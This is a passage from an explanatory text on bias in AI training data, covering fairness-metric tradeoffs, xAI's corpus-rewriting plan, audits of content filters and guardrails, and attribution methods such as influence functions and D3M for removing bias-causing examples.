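| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Shortlisted applicants who are qualified | 80% | 50% | 36% |

Deleting the 60 records made the shortlisting rates equal but the error rates unequal. It also widened the gap in precision (the last row) from 30 to 44 percentage points. The deleted records therefore count as biased if we measure shortlisting rates, but as useful if we measure error rates or precision.

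A better choice of records could not have made all of these measures equal. Let b be the base rate, h the share of qualified applicants the model shortlists, and f the share of unqualified applicants it shortlists. Then

$$\text{shortlisting rate} = hb + f(1-b), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose a model shortlists the same share of qualified applicants in both groups, and the same share of unqualified applicants, but the share of applicants who are qualified differs between the groups. The overall shortlisting rates must then differ too, unless the model shortlists qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. Precision, the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified, must also differ, unless the model shortlists no unqualified applicants or no qualified ones.

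The dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was partly about how to measure bias. ProPublica compared how often Black and white defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high risk. The software's maker replied that a high rating was about equally likely to prove correct for both groups. When reoffending rates differ between groups, high ratings can be equally accurate for both even though one group has more false alarms.

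This arithmetic rules out perfect equality on every measure, but a developer can still improve several measures at once. If a model does badly on group B because many of B's labels are wrong, correcting those labels may help the model identify more of B's qualified people with fewer false positives.

### The world as it is or as it ought to be

People often disagree about which rule to use because they disagree about whether training data should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be.

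People who want data to describe the world as it is can point out that users ask models for facts. If developers edited a corpus so that half of all nurses were men, a model trained on it could give a wrong answer to someone planning a recruitment campaign. Someone also has to decide what a better world looks like, and the staff of a few companies have no special authority to do so. Corrections can go too far. Axios' *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025) reports that Google and Meta apparently tried to correct for a lack of diversity in their training images, and that their models then produced pictures of Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis.

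One argument for using data that describes a better world is that present patterns partly result from past discrimination. A model that screens job applicants using those patterns helps continue them, even if every record is accurate. Models can also exaggerate a pattern. If 90% of nurses are women, a model that always picks the most likely word will write "she" for every nurse.

The two sides have more in common than this suggests, because a lot of training data does not describe the world as it is. For example, Guilbeault and colleagues found a false age gap between working women and men in online images. Correcting it would make the data more accurate and remove a stereotype. Describing the world "as it is" is also an imprecise standard, since the share of nurses who are women varies by country and decade, and a developer has to choose which country and decade to use.

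People still disagree about how to treat patterns that are accurate but that many consider unjust. The right answer depends on how people use the model. A model should give the true figure when a user asks how many nurses are women, but it should ignore that figure when ranking applicants for a nursing job. The same pretrained model may do both tasks, which is a good reason to keep accurate statistics in the pretraining data and correct the ranking program separately.

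### xAI's plan to rewrite its training data

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, was unhappy with Grok's answers to divisive questions. In a post on 21 June 2025, which Axios quotes, he announced a much larger correction than deleting examples. He said xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain Grok on the result, because there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data".

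Musk also asked users of his social network X for "divisive facts" to use in training, by which he meant things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". According to PBS, the replies included claims that second-hand smoke exposure is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

The plan was close to a label rule for ordinary text, because its stated test was whether a passage was true, which is reasonable for factual claims. Its weakness was that Grok would be the judge. Grok had been trained on uncorrected data, so it could miss the errors it had picked up from that data or write them into the new text. A man with strong opinions on the disputed questions also owned most of the company that would check Grok's work.

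Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, compared the plan to the rewriting of history in George Orwell's *1984*. He thought Musk was going to change the data because he had failed to align Grok with his own beliefs. Marcus argued that leading models give similar answers because their developers train them on much the same internet text, which fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that corpora are closely similar. He also doubted that the plan would work, because there is too much text to rewrite by hand, automating the work to Musk's satisfaction would be hard, and a model trained on altered text might do worse on other tests.

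Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk fired from Twitter in 2022, told Axios that other companies were already discussing how to steer their models' answers and that Musk was merely open about it. She suggested treating powerful models more like public utilities.

Grok's answers moved to the right within weeks, probably because of new instructions rather than new training data. Fortune (2025) reported in July that these instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased, and an expert attributed the shift to them. A developer can change such instructions in minutes without retraining the model.

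In September 2025, Musk described how the plan would work. Grok would look at a Wikipedia page, work out what was true, partly true, false or missing, and "remove the falsehoods, correct the half-truths, and add missing context". TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents this as a way of cleaning Grok's training data, and quotes Musk as saying that the method also applied to books, PDFs and websites.

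The visible result was Grokipedia, a Grok-written online encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, reported that many articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, judged that it was good at finding obscure details despite its many errors. Grokipedia is a separate product, so it does not show that xAI retrained Grok on rewritten text. But it is the best public evidence of how well Grok can rewrite text, and its errors are a bad sign for a rewritten corpus that was supposed to have fewer of them.

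Outsiders have also had trouble following Grokipedia's corrections, even though it has a public log, albeit an incomplete one. A privately rewritten training corpus would have no such log. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April and early August 2026. The log also listed some edits as rejected although Grok had apparently made them. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported at the end of September that Grok was processing suggestions again.

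It is not publicly known whether xAI carried out the plan. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (xAI, 2026) describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, mainly from the public internet, which the company "curated and filtered for quality and safety", as well as synthetic data made with Grok and other xAI models. The synthetic data could include rewritten books or web pages, or practice problems in mathematics, but xAI does not specify. SpaceXAI (2026), as the company is now called, describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, so the two have the same pretraining.

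xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives one figure for bias. The company asked the model about contentious issues in opposing ways, and counted how often it favoured one side or gave an opinion where it should have stayed neutral. The rate was 20.4%. xAI reports neither which side the model favoured nor the rate for any earlier version of Grok, so the figure cannot show whether changes to the data made Grok more neutral.

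## Filtering large collections by content

Nobody can read billions of web pages, so developers mostly use programs to remove objectionable text from a corpus. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that developers filter with word lists, toxicity classifiers, classifiers that favour text resembling a "high-quality" sample, and lists of blocked web addresses. Some developers instead take text only from sources they trust.

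Developers' reports on their models have become less informative about filtering over time. Google's report on its Gemma models mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers", and Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, some developers say they filter data for safety, but none describe the method, the amount they remove or the measured effect on the model. Researchers have therefore tested filters they could obtain or rebuild, and the leading developers may now use different ones.

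### Word lists and blocked addresses

A word-list filter removes any text that contains a word on a given list. The best-known list is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", often called the Shutterstock list after the stock-photo company. It was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. C4, an English web corpus of 156 billion tokens, excludes every page that contained any word on this list.

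In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the pages deleted from C4. They sorted 100,000 of these pages by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample of deleted pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

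The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. The software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some web pages, but such errors alone are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. One likely cause is that the list includes reclaimed slurs.

Deleting every page that contains a listed word also removes long pages more often than short ones, because they have more chances to contain one. Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed about 8% of C4's pages but 21% of its tokens, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. Hateful pages that used no listed word stayed in the dataset. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using such lists to filter web data.

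Word lists differ in what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried Hatebase, a list of slurs, on samples of web pages. Its five most frequent matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". The Shutterstock list's top five were all words for sex, nudity or body parts.

A developer can also block whole websites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes UT1, a set of blocklists that schools commonly use to control internet access. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. The filter checks only a page's address, so it needs little computation but cannot separate good pages from bad ones on the same site. The adult section includes several social networks where users can post sexual material, so blocking them removes everyone else's posts too. Abuse on unlisted sites stays in the corpus.

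### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a sentence or page is abusive. It learns to do this from examples that people have labelled, and the developer chooses the probability above which to remove text. It can catch an insult that contains no swear word, but its estimates reflect the judgments of the people who labelled its examples.

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared three classifiers that developers have used on real training data. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the classifier from Dolma, an open corpus, flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. The researchers did not have people label the sentences, so the comparison cannot establish which classifier was right. But a developer's choice among these classifiers determines which sentences are treated as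 toxic.

### Similarity to "high-quality" text

Developers use quality filters to remove spam, menus and other junk, and sometimes expect them to remove abuse as well. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a reference collection (Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit) from random web pages. Pages that resembled the reference collection were more likely to stay in the training data.

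Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Topic had a large effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Newspapers from richer, better educated and more urban areas also scored higher, but these effects were each modest. Where local home values were twice as high, for example, scores were one percentage point higher. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

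The filter was also a poor measure of quality in the ordinary sense. It gave articles from unreliable news outlets about the same scores as articles from reliable ones, and it scored fan fiction higher than Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied whose web pages filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' occupations and locations, and tested ten filters that select pages for quality or for English. When their version of the GPT-3 filter removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed a third of the pages from home inspectors' sites and nearly a quarter of those from estate agents' sites. Across the model-based quality filters, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

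One of the filters for English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores.

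### Choosing trusted sources from the start

A developer who doesn't trust filters can choose better sources from the start. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes training data for GPT-NL, a language model funded by the Dutch government. The public part contains about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, along with larger amounts of English and code. The team accepted sources that were useful, allowed commercial use, and did not contain large amounts of harmful or biased text. They rejected Reddit and nearly all of Common Crawl. They also left out Wikipedia, but only because of its licence.

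The team then filtered the datasets they had chosen. One of their programs scores how Dutch a text is, and it may give dialects a low score. Staff therefore read examples close to each cut-off and adjusted the cut-offs separately for each dataset. After filtering, they assessed each dataset's risk of making the model harmful. They could reject risky datasets or repeat them less often in training than safer ones, and they published the risk levels with the corpus. They knowingly kept archives that contain a lot of harmful text because they also document Dutch history and culture.

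Trusted sources can also be skewed. Municipal council documents supply 14.1 billion of the Dutch tokens, or almost 40%, so a model trained only on this corpus would learn much of its Dutch from local government. The corpus also has little recent information. To include more authors, the team added machine-translated transcripts of YouTube videos. The model's full training data also includes about 25 billion further Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners. Van Oort and colleagues do not count how often different groups of people appear. Their approach probably avoids a lot of abuse, but nobody has shown that it represents people more evenly.

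### Which people the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on people's names. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, used software to find the names, and looked up each person's sex and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They divided people into Western and "post-colonial", which covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

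| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
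| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed women at a higher rate than men, while the quality filters removed men at a higher rate. Origin mattered less, and its effect varied from filter to filter.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm systematically makes women rarer in training data. The effect is fairly consistent in direction but small across the whole corpus. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% (calculated from the table) after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The Reddit-based quality filter would have raised their share to 24.7%. A developer who used both filters would probably end up with a higher share of women than before filtering.

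The loss is more concentrated than the averages show. Among Western women in the sentences flagged by the word lists and classifiers, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. The developers intended some of this removal. The researchers say that such removal is not necessarily bad, although it makes particular kinds of people rarer in the data.

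The quality filters' effect on men is harder to explain. It may come from the topics of the pages on which men appear. Removing abuse does not explain it, because the Wikipedia-based filter kept more than 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. The study covers only people well known enough to have a database entry and leaves out words such as "she", "Nigerian" or "lesbian", so results for ordinary people could differ.

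### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

A second audit covered some of those words. In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters on sentences from about 103,000 Common Crawl documents: the two word lists, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which normally run while a model is in use: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which academic researchers developed. The table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that each program flagged.

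| Program | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
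| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The guardrails and the Shutterstock list flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. The contrast was sharpest between regions, with Llama Guard flagging 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined and 6.5% for Western Europe. Stranisci and colleagues call this pattern "epistemic erasure" because filters can remove text about marginalised groups before training and again when the model is in use.

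Only one of the four filters, the Shutterstock list, flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often, because its slurs mostly target other groups. The conclusion that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups is therefore too strong.

Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the percentages only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the percentages also don't describe the web as a whole. This explains why the Shutterstock list flagged about half of the sentences about men here, but only about 2% in the earlier study. But the numbers don't fit that description either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender people they add up to 77%. The stated sizes of the sets of sentences don't add up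 either. The comparisons between groups may still hold, but the table does not show that a word list would remove 77% of all text about transgender people.

The Central American figures need particular care because rates so close to 100% could arise if many of the sentences came from a few similar pages, such as sexual advertisements. The audit does not rule this out.

Stranisci and colleagues then compared the programs' decisions with those of two linguistics students, who judged 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. They most often kept a sentence because it contained practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier had flagged.

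These percentages are probably higher than for flagged text in general, because the sample favoured sentences on which the programs disagreed. Two students are also too few to represent the range of opinion, and they agreed only moderately. Some judgments are hard to reconcile. One advertisement for escorts was marked for keeping because deleting it could leave sex workers unrepresented, while another was marked for removal because it treated women as objects. The researchers describe this part of the audit as a first pass.

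### How OpenAI's image filter reduced the number of women

The best-documented case of a developer finding and correcting this problem is OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2, a program that generates pictures from descriptions. In 2022, OpenAI explained how it had prepared the training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It wanted to remove the violent and sexual ones.

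The company began with a few hundred examples of images to remove and images to keep, and trained classifiers on them. It then had people label images that were hard to classify, and retrained the classifiers. It set the cut-off to catch almost every bad image, even if that meant removing many good ones, because adding knowledge to a model later is easier than removing it. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

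To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But when researchers asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men.

OpenAI then measured the skew by counting words in the captions. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. If the two words had initially been equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That change is small compared with the difference in the pictures of CEOs. Perhaps the filters removed a much larger share of some kinds of pictures than of others, or the model exaggerated the skew. OpenAI published no count of the generated pictures, so the CEO example is better evidence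 of the effect's direction than of its size.

OpenAI corrected the skew by reweighting, or making some of the remaining images count more in training. It trained another classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one. If that probability was 80%, images of that kind were four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each remaining one counted four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. After OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples of bias OpenAI had found.

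OpenAI used the weights only to undo the damage from filtering. The model trained on unfiltered data already drew too few female CEOs, and OpenAI did not try to fix that. The weights also cannot bring back deleted pictures. They make the remaining pictures of women count more, so the model learns from a narrower set of examples.

### Why filters remove a group along with the abuse

OpenAI suggested two causes for the skew, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* names both again for a later model. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifier itself may have been biased. The same two causes apply to text. The share of a group's examples that a filter removes is

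$$r = ac + (1-a)f$$

where a is the share of the group's examples that are abusive, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless examples that it removes by mistake.

Suppose that 10% of web pages about lesbians are pornographic, and that a word list removes 90% of these. Suppose it also removes 20% of the harmless pages, because pages about marriage law or health often contain the word "sex". The list then removes 27% of all pages about lesbians, and two-thirds of the pages it removes are harmless. If only 1% of pages about teachers are pornographic, and the list removes 90% of these and 2% of the rest, it removes about 3% of all pages about teachers.

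In this example, the list reduces the pornographic share of pages about lesbians from 10% to about 1.4%. But it also removes more than a quarter of all the pages about them, including much of what they might have written about their own lives. Any filter will have this effect if it relies on words or images that often appear with a group in abusive and non-abusive examples alike.

### The case for filtering, and how to do it better

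Developers who filter can reply that unfiltered data harms the same people. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *An Analysis of Undesirable Content in the Common Crawl Corpus*, found hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl even after filtering. OpenAI warned that a model trained on unfiltered images might produce explicit pictures that nobody asked for. If many of the pictures of women in a dataset are pornographic, keeping them all preserves the number of women but teaches the model a degrading association. Lucy and colleagues add that some authors would prefer to be left out of training data.

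This is a good argument for filtering, but it does not justify a filter that removes so much harmless text. One remedy is to use the word list only to select pages for a classifier that takes context into account, and then remove only the pages the classifier flags. Udagawa and colleagues' classifier, for example, could separate sentences about Asian people from sentences about Asian food. But context alone will not solve the problem. The three guardrails in the 2026 audit are large language models that process whole sentences, yet they flagged transgender mentions far more often than cisgender ones.

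Developers therefore also need to check a filter's errors separately for each group. Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to do this, though Dolma's creators did test their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. Developers can start by comparing removal rates, but they shouldn't aim for equal rates when one group attracts more abuse than another. It is better to compare f, the share of each group's harmless text that the filter removes. To estimate it, people who know the group have to read a sample of its text, including pages the filter kept.

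Developers do not have to delete everything they flag. GPT-NL's team repeats risky datasets less often, and Meta's developers identified toxic text in Llama 3's data but left it in so they could use the information later. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing each word list along with how often it flags text about different groups. Dodge and colleagues could examine what C4's filters removed only because the filtering steps were public.

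## Tracing a model's bias to individual examples and removing them

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior, such as writing "he" after "the engineer said that", whereas a filter selects examples by their content. This means estimating what the model would do if it had never seen the example. If these estimates were reliable, a developer could apply the effect rule and delete the examples that widen a gap between groups.

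### Estimating the effect of one example

Retraining the model without each example in turn would directly show how much each one contributes to the bias, but it would take far too long. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 conversations took 24 hours on one chip. Repeating this once for each conversation would take about 27 years. Pretraining uses far more examples, and each run requires far more computation.

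Influence functions replace these runs with a calculation on a single trained model. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. An influence function estimates how a behaviour f would change if the training example z counted slightly more:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

Here θ is the list of the model's weights after training. The behaviour f(θ) is a single number, such as how much more probability the model gives to "he" than to "she". L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures the model's error on z. ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. The gradient on the right describes how training on z would change the weights, and the one on the left describes how the weights affect the behaviour. ⊤ means that the two sides are multiplied together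 into one number.

H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the average loss over all training examples curves as the weights change. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the other examples limit how far the weights move, so multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the effect of z in those directions. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

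A positive score means that giving z more weight would increase f. Deleting z from a set of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in f is −I/n.

The formula is easier to check on a model with only one weight. Suppose the model is the average of 100 exam scores, and the average is 50. With squared error as the loss, the formula reduces to the distance between a score and the average, so a score of 90 has an influence of 40. The formula predicts that deleting this score will lower the average by 40/100, or 0.4, and the actual drop is 0.404.

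H is hard to use for a large network because it has a row and a column for every weight. A model with a billion weights would need a table of 10¹⁸ numbers, and the computation needed to invert the table grows with the cube of the number of weights. Researchers therefore approximate H. One common method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately. Methods that need less computation leave H out and compare only gradients.

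### An early case in word embeddings

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues used influence functions to trace gender bias to newspaper articles. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers measured bias with a standard test of whether science words are closer to male words and arts words closer to female words, where a score of 0 is neutral. Embeddings trained on 20 years of New York Times articles scored 1.14.

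The researchers estimated how deleting each article would change the score. They then deleted sets of articles, trained new embeddings and compared the results with the predictions, which were almost perfectly accurate (r² was at least 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit). Deleting the 10,000 articles with the largest predicted contribution, less than 1% of the corpus, cut the score from 1.35 to 0.11, even in a different kind of embedding from the one used to choose them. Deleting sets chosen using the estimates changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets.

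Most of the articles that increased the bias contained no prejudice. They included obituaries of male scientists and a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. Articles that reduced it included interviews with female doctors and a report on the pay gap in astronomy. A filter would have kept all of these. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related ones, so simply counting the test words would miss them too. In a smaller corpus taken from Wikipedia, deleting the ten articles that influence functions ranked highest lowered the bias score by 40%, compared with 4% for the ten that a counting method ranked highest.

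These results are weaker than they look because the test relies on a short list of words, some of them rare. A few articles can greatly shift the position of a rare word such as "astronomy". Deleting 0.07% of the New York Times articles reversed the score, but so few articles probably weren't the source of the newspaper's gender stereotypes. A second measure of bias also improved, but the researchers calculated it from the same words.

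A follow-up, *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020), describes fine-tuning word embeddings to undo the effect of examples that increase bias or to reinforce examples that reduce it. This also lowered the score on the same kind of test.

### How D3M selects examples for removal

Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies attribution to neural networks that classify images or sentences. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, the conference version of the paper by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, illustrates the method with the celebrity photographs. A model that sorts these faces into young and old does badly on old women and young men, and D3M looks for the training photographs responsible for those errors.

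It begins by calculating attribution scores with a datamodel, a simple formula that uses the list of photographs a network trained on to predict how well the network will classify one test photograph. Each training photograph has a score, and the prediction is the sum of the scores of the photographs the network trained on. A positive score means the training photograph helps the network classify the test photograph correctly, and a negative score means it hurts.

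A method called TRAK estimates these scores. It trains a network, records the gradient for each photograph and compresses the gradients. It then calculates the scores as if the network were a simpler, linear model with the compressed gradients as its input. The researchers average the scores over 100 trials to reduce the effect of chance.

The next step is to average the scores for each group. This requires a small validation set of photographs kept out of training and labeled with each person's group. Every training photograph then has one average score for old women, another for young men, and so on.

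D3M combines these averages into one number, giving more weight to the groups on which the network does worst:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_{g} e^{\beta \ell_g}\, \tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g} e^{\beta \ell_g}}$$

A is the combined score of training photograph i, τ(g) is its average score for group g, and ℓ is the network's average loss on that group. The constant β controls how much extra weight the worst groups get. At 0 every group counts equally, and at very high values only the worst group counts. Jain and colleagues set it to 1 and did not tune it.

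Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. Their weights are proportional to e^0.2 (about 1.22) and e^1.0 (about 2.72), which gives 0.31 and 0.69. A training photograph scores +0.5 for the first group, which the network already handles well, and −0.4 for the second. Its combined score is 0.31 × 0.5 − 0.69 × 0.4, or about −0.12. D3M deletes every photograph with a negative combined score, so it deletes this one. With equal weights, the score would have been +0.05, and D3M would have kept the photograph. After the deletions, the developer trains a new network on the remaining photographs.

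### How well D3M works

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on four tasks, each with a known shortcut. Two use photographs of faces. In the third, most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. In the fourth, the model judges how two sentences are related, and words such as "not" misleadingly suggest a contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Balancing makes the groups equally common in training, either by deleting examples from the larger groups or by sampling the smaller ones more often.

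| Method | Group labels needed | Young or old | Blond or not | Birds | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Balancing by deletion | All data | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Balancing by sampling | All data | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| D3M without group labels | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

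D3M did at least as well as balancing on every task, but it clearly beat both forms of balancing only on the sentence pairs. Its main advantage is that it needs group labels only for the small validation set. It also deletes fewer examples. Balancing the 50,000 age photographs by deletion removes 30,000 of them, while D3M removed about 10,000 and did better.

Among the discarded photographs, those of young people with grey hair and of old people with stubble or bushy eyebrows had the lowest scores. A large share of the photographs in these categories were mislabelled. Where the age label is wrong, researchers could correct it instead of deleting the photograph. Deleting the five worst categories entirely also raised worst-group accuracy, from 56.7% to 68.4%. This method is cruder than D3M, but a person can understand and check it.

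The version without group labels finds the groups itself. It assumes that when a network processes some photographs differently from the rest, its predictions for them depend on different training examples. The method puts the attribution scores of all the validation photographs in a table and finds the direction in which they vary most. It treats the photographs at one end of that direction as the neglected group, then runs D3M as usual. This was fully automatic for three of the tasks, but for the sentence pairs the researchers looked at several directions and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation.

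This method can find groups that are unrelated to social categories. In ImageNet, it separated pictures of tench, a fish, by whether a person was also visible, such as someone holding the fish, and pictures of cauliflower by whether it was cooked. Such shortcuts are useful to know about, but a developer worried about discrimination would still have to check whether the method had found the social groups of concern.

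All of these models are image or sentence classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. Each test example has one correct answer, so the gap the developer wants to close is easy to define. The evidence is weaker for language models, which write open-ended text and learn from much larger and more repetitive datasets. The experiments below also mostly target toxic or unsafe text rather than differences between social groups.

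### Removing toxic text from a language model's training data

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried deleting the documents that contributed most to toxic output. They trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on a billion tokens of web text, used influence functions to rank the documents by that contribution, deleted the highest-ranked ones, and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of it reduced toxicity by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

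Ordinary filters did better in the same study. The researchers had the model continue each prompt 25 times, took the highest score a toxicity classifier gave any continuation, and averaged these scores over all prompts. The unfiltered model scored 0.557. Deleting documents that contained banned words lowered the score to 0.413, and deleting those that a toxicity classifier flagged lowered it to 0.339, a fall of 39%. The comparison favours the filters somewhat, because the researchers replaced the filtered documents with clean text and used the same classifier to filter documents and to measure the result. Even so, it gives developers little reason to choose influence-based deletion over a filter.

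The researchers attributed the failure partly to the scores. Documents with high influence often contained many common words and punctuation marks unrelated to toxicity. A single score for a long document also hides a short toxic passage in it. They therefore scored each token separately, subtracting its influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. They selected the tokens with high scores and their immediate neighbours, up to a limit of 2% of all tokens.

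Ordinary training makes the next token in a document more probable. The new method, IF-Guide, keeps the selected tokens in the training data but trains the model to make them less probable. It lowered the toxicity score of Pythia-160M to 0.101. In a model with a billion weights, the score fell from 0.585 to 0.118, but that model then predicted ordinary web text less well than an untreated model with 410 million weights. The loss of quality was much smaller when the researchers used IF-Guide to fine-tune a model they had already trained.

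Part of the success may be specific to the classifier, because it both chose the toxic examples for the influence calculation and scored the results. The billion-weight model improved less, from 0.548 to 0.245, when scored by a second classifier built to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping. This result is the closest to social bias, but it measures how often the text is offensive and does not compare how the model treats different groups.

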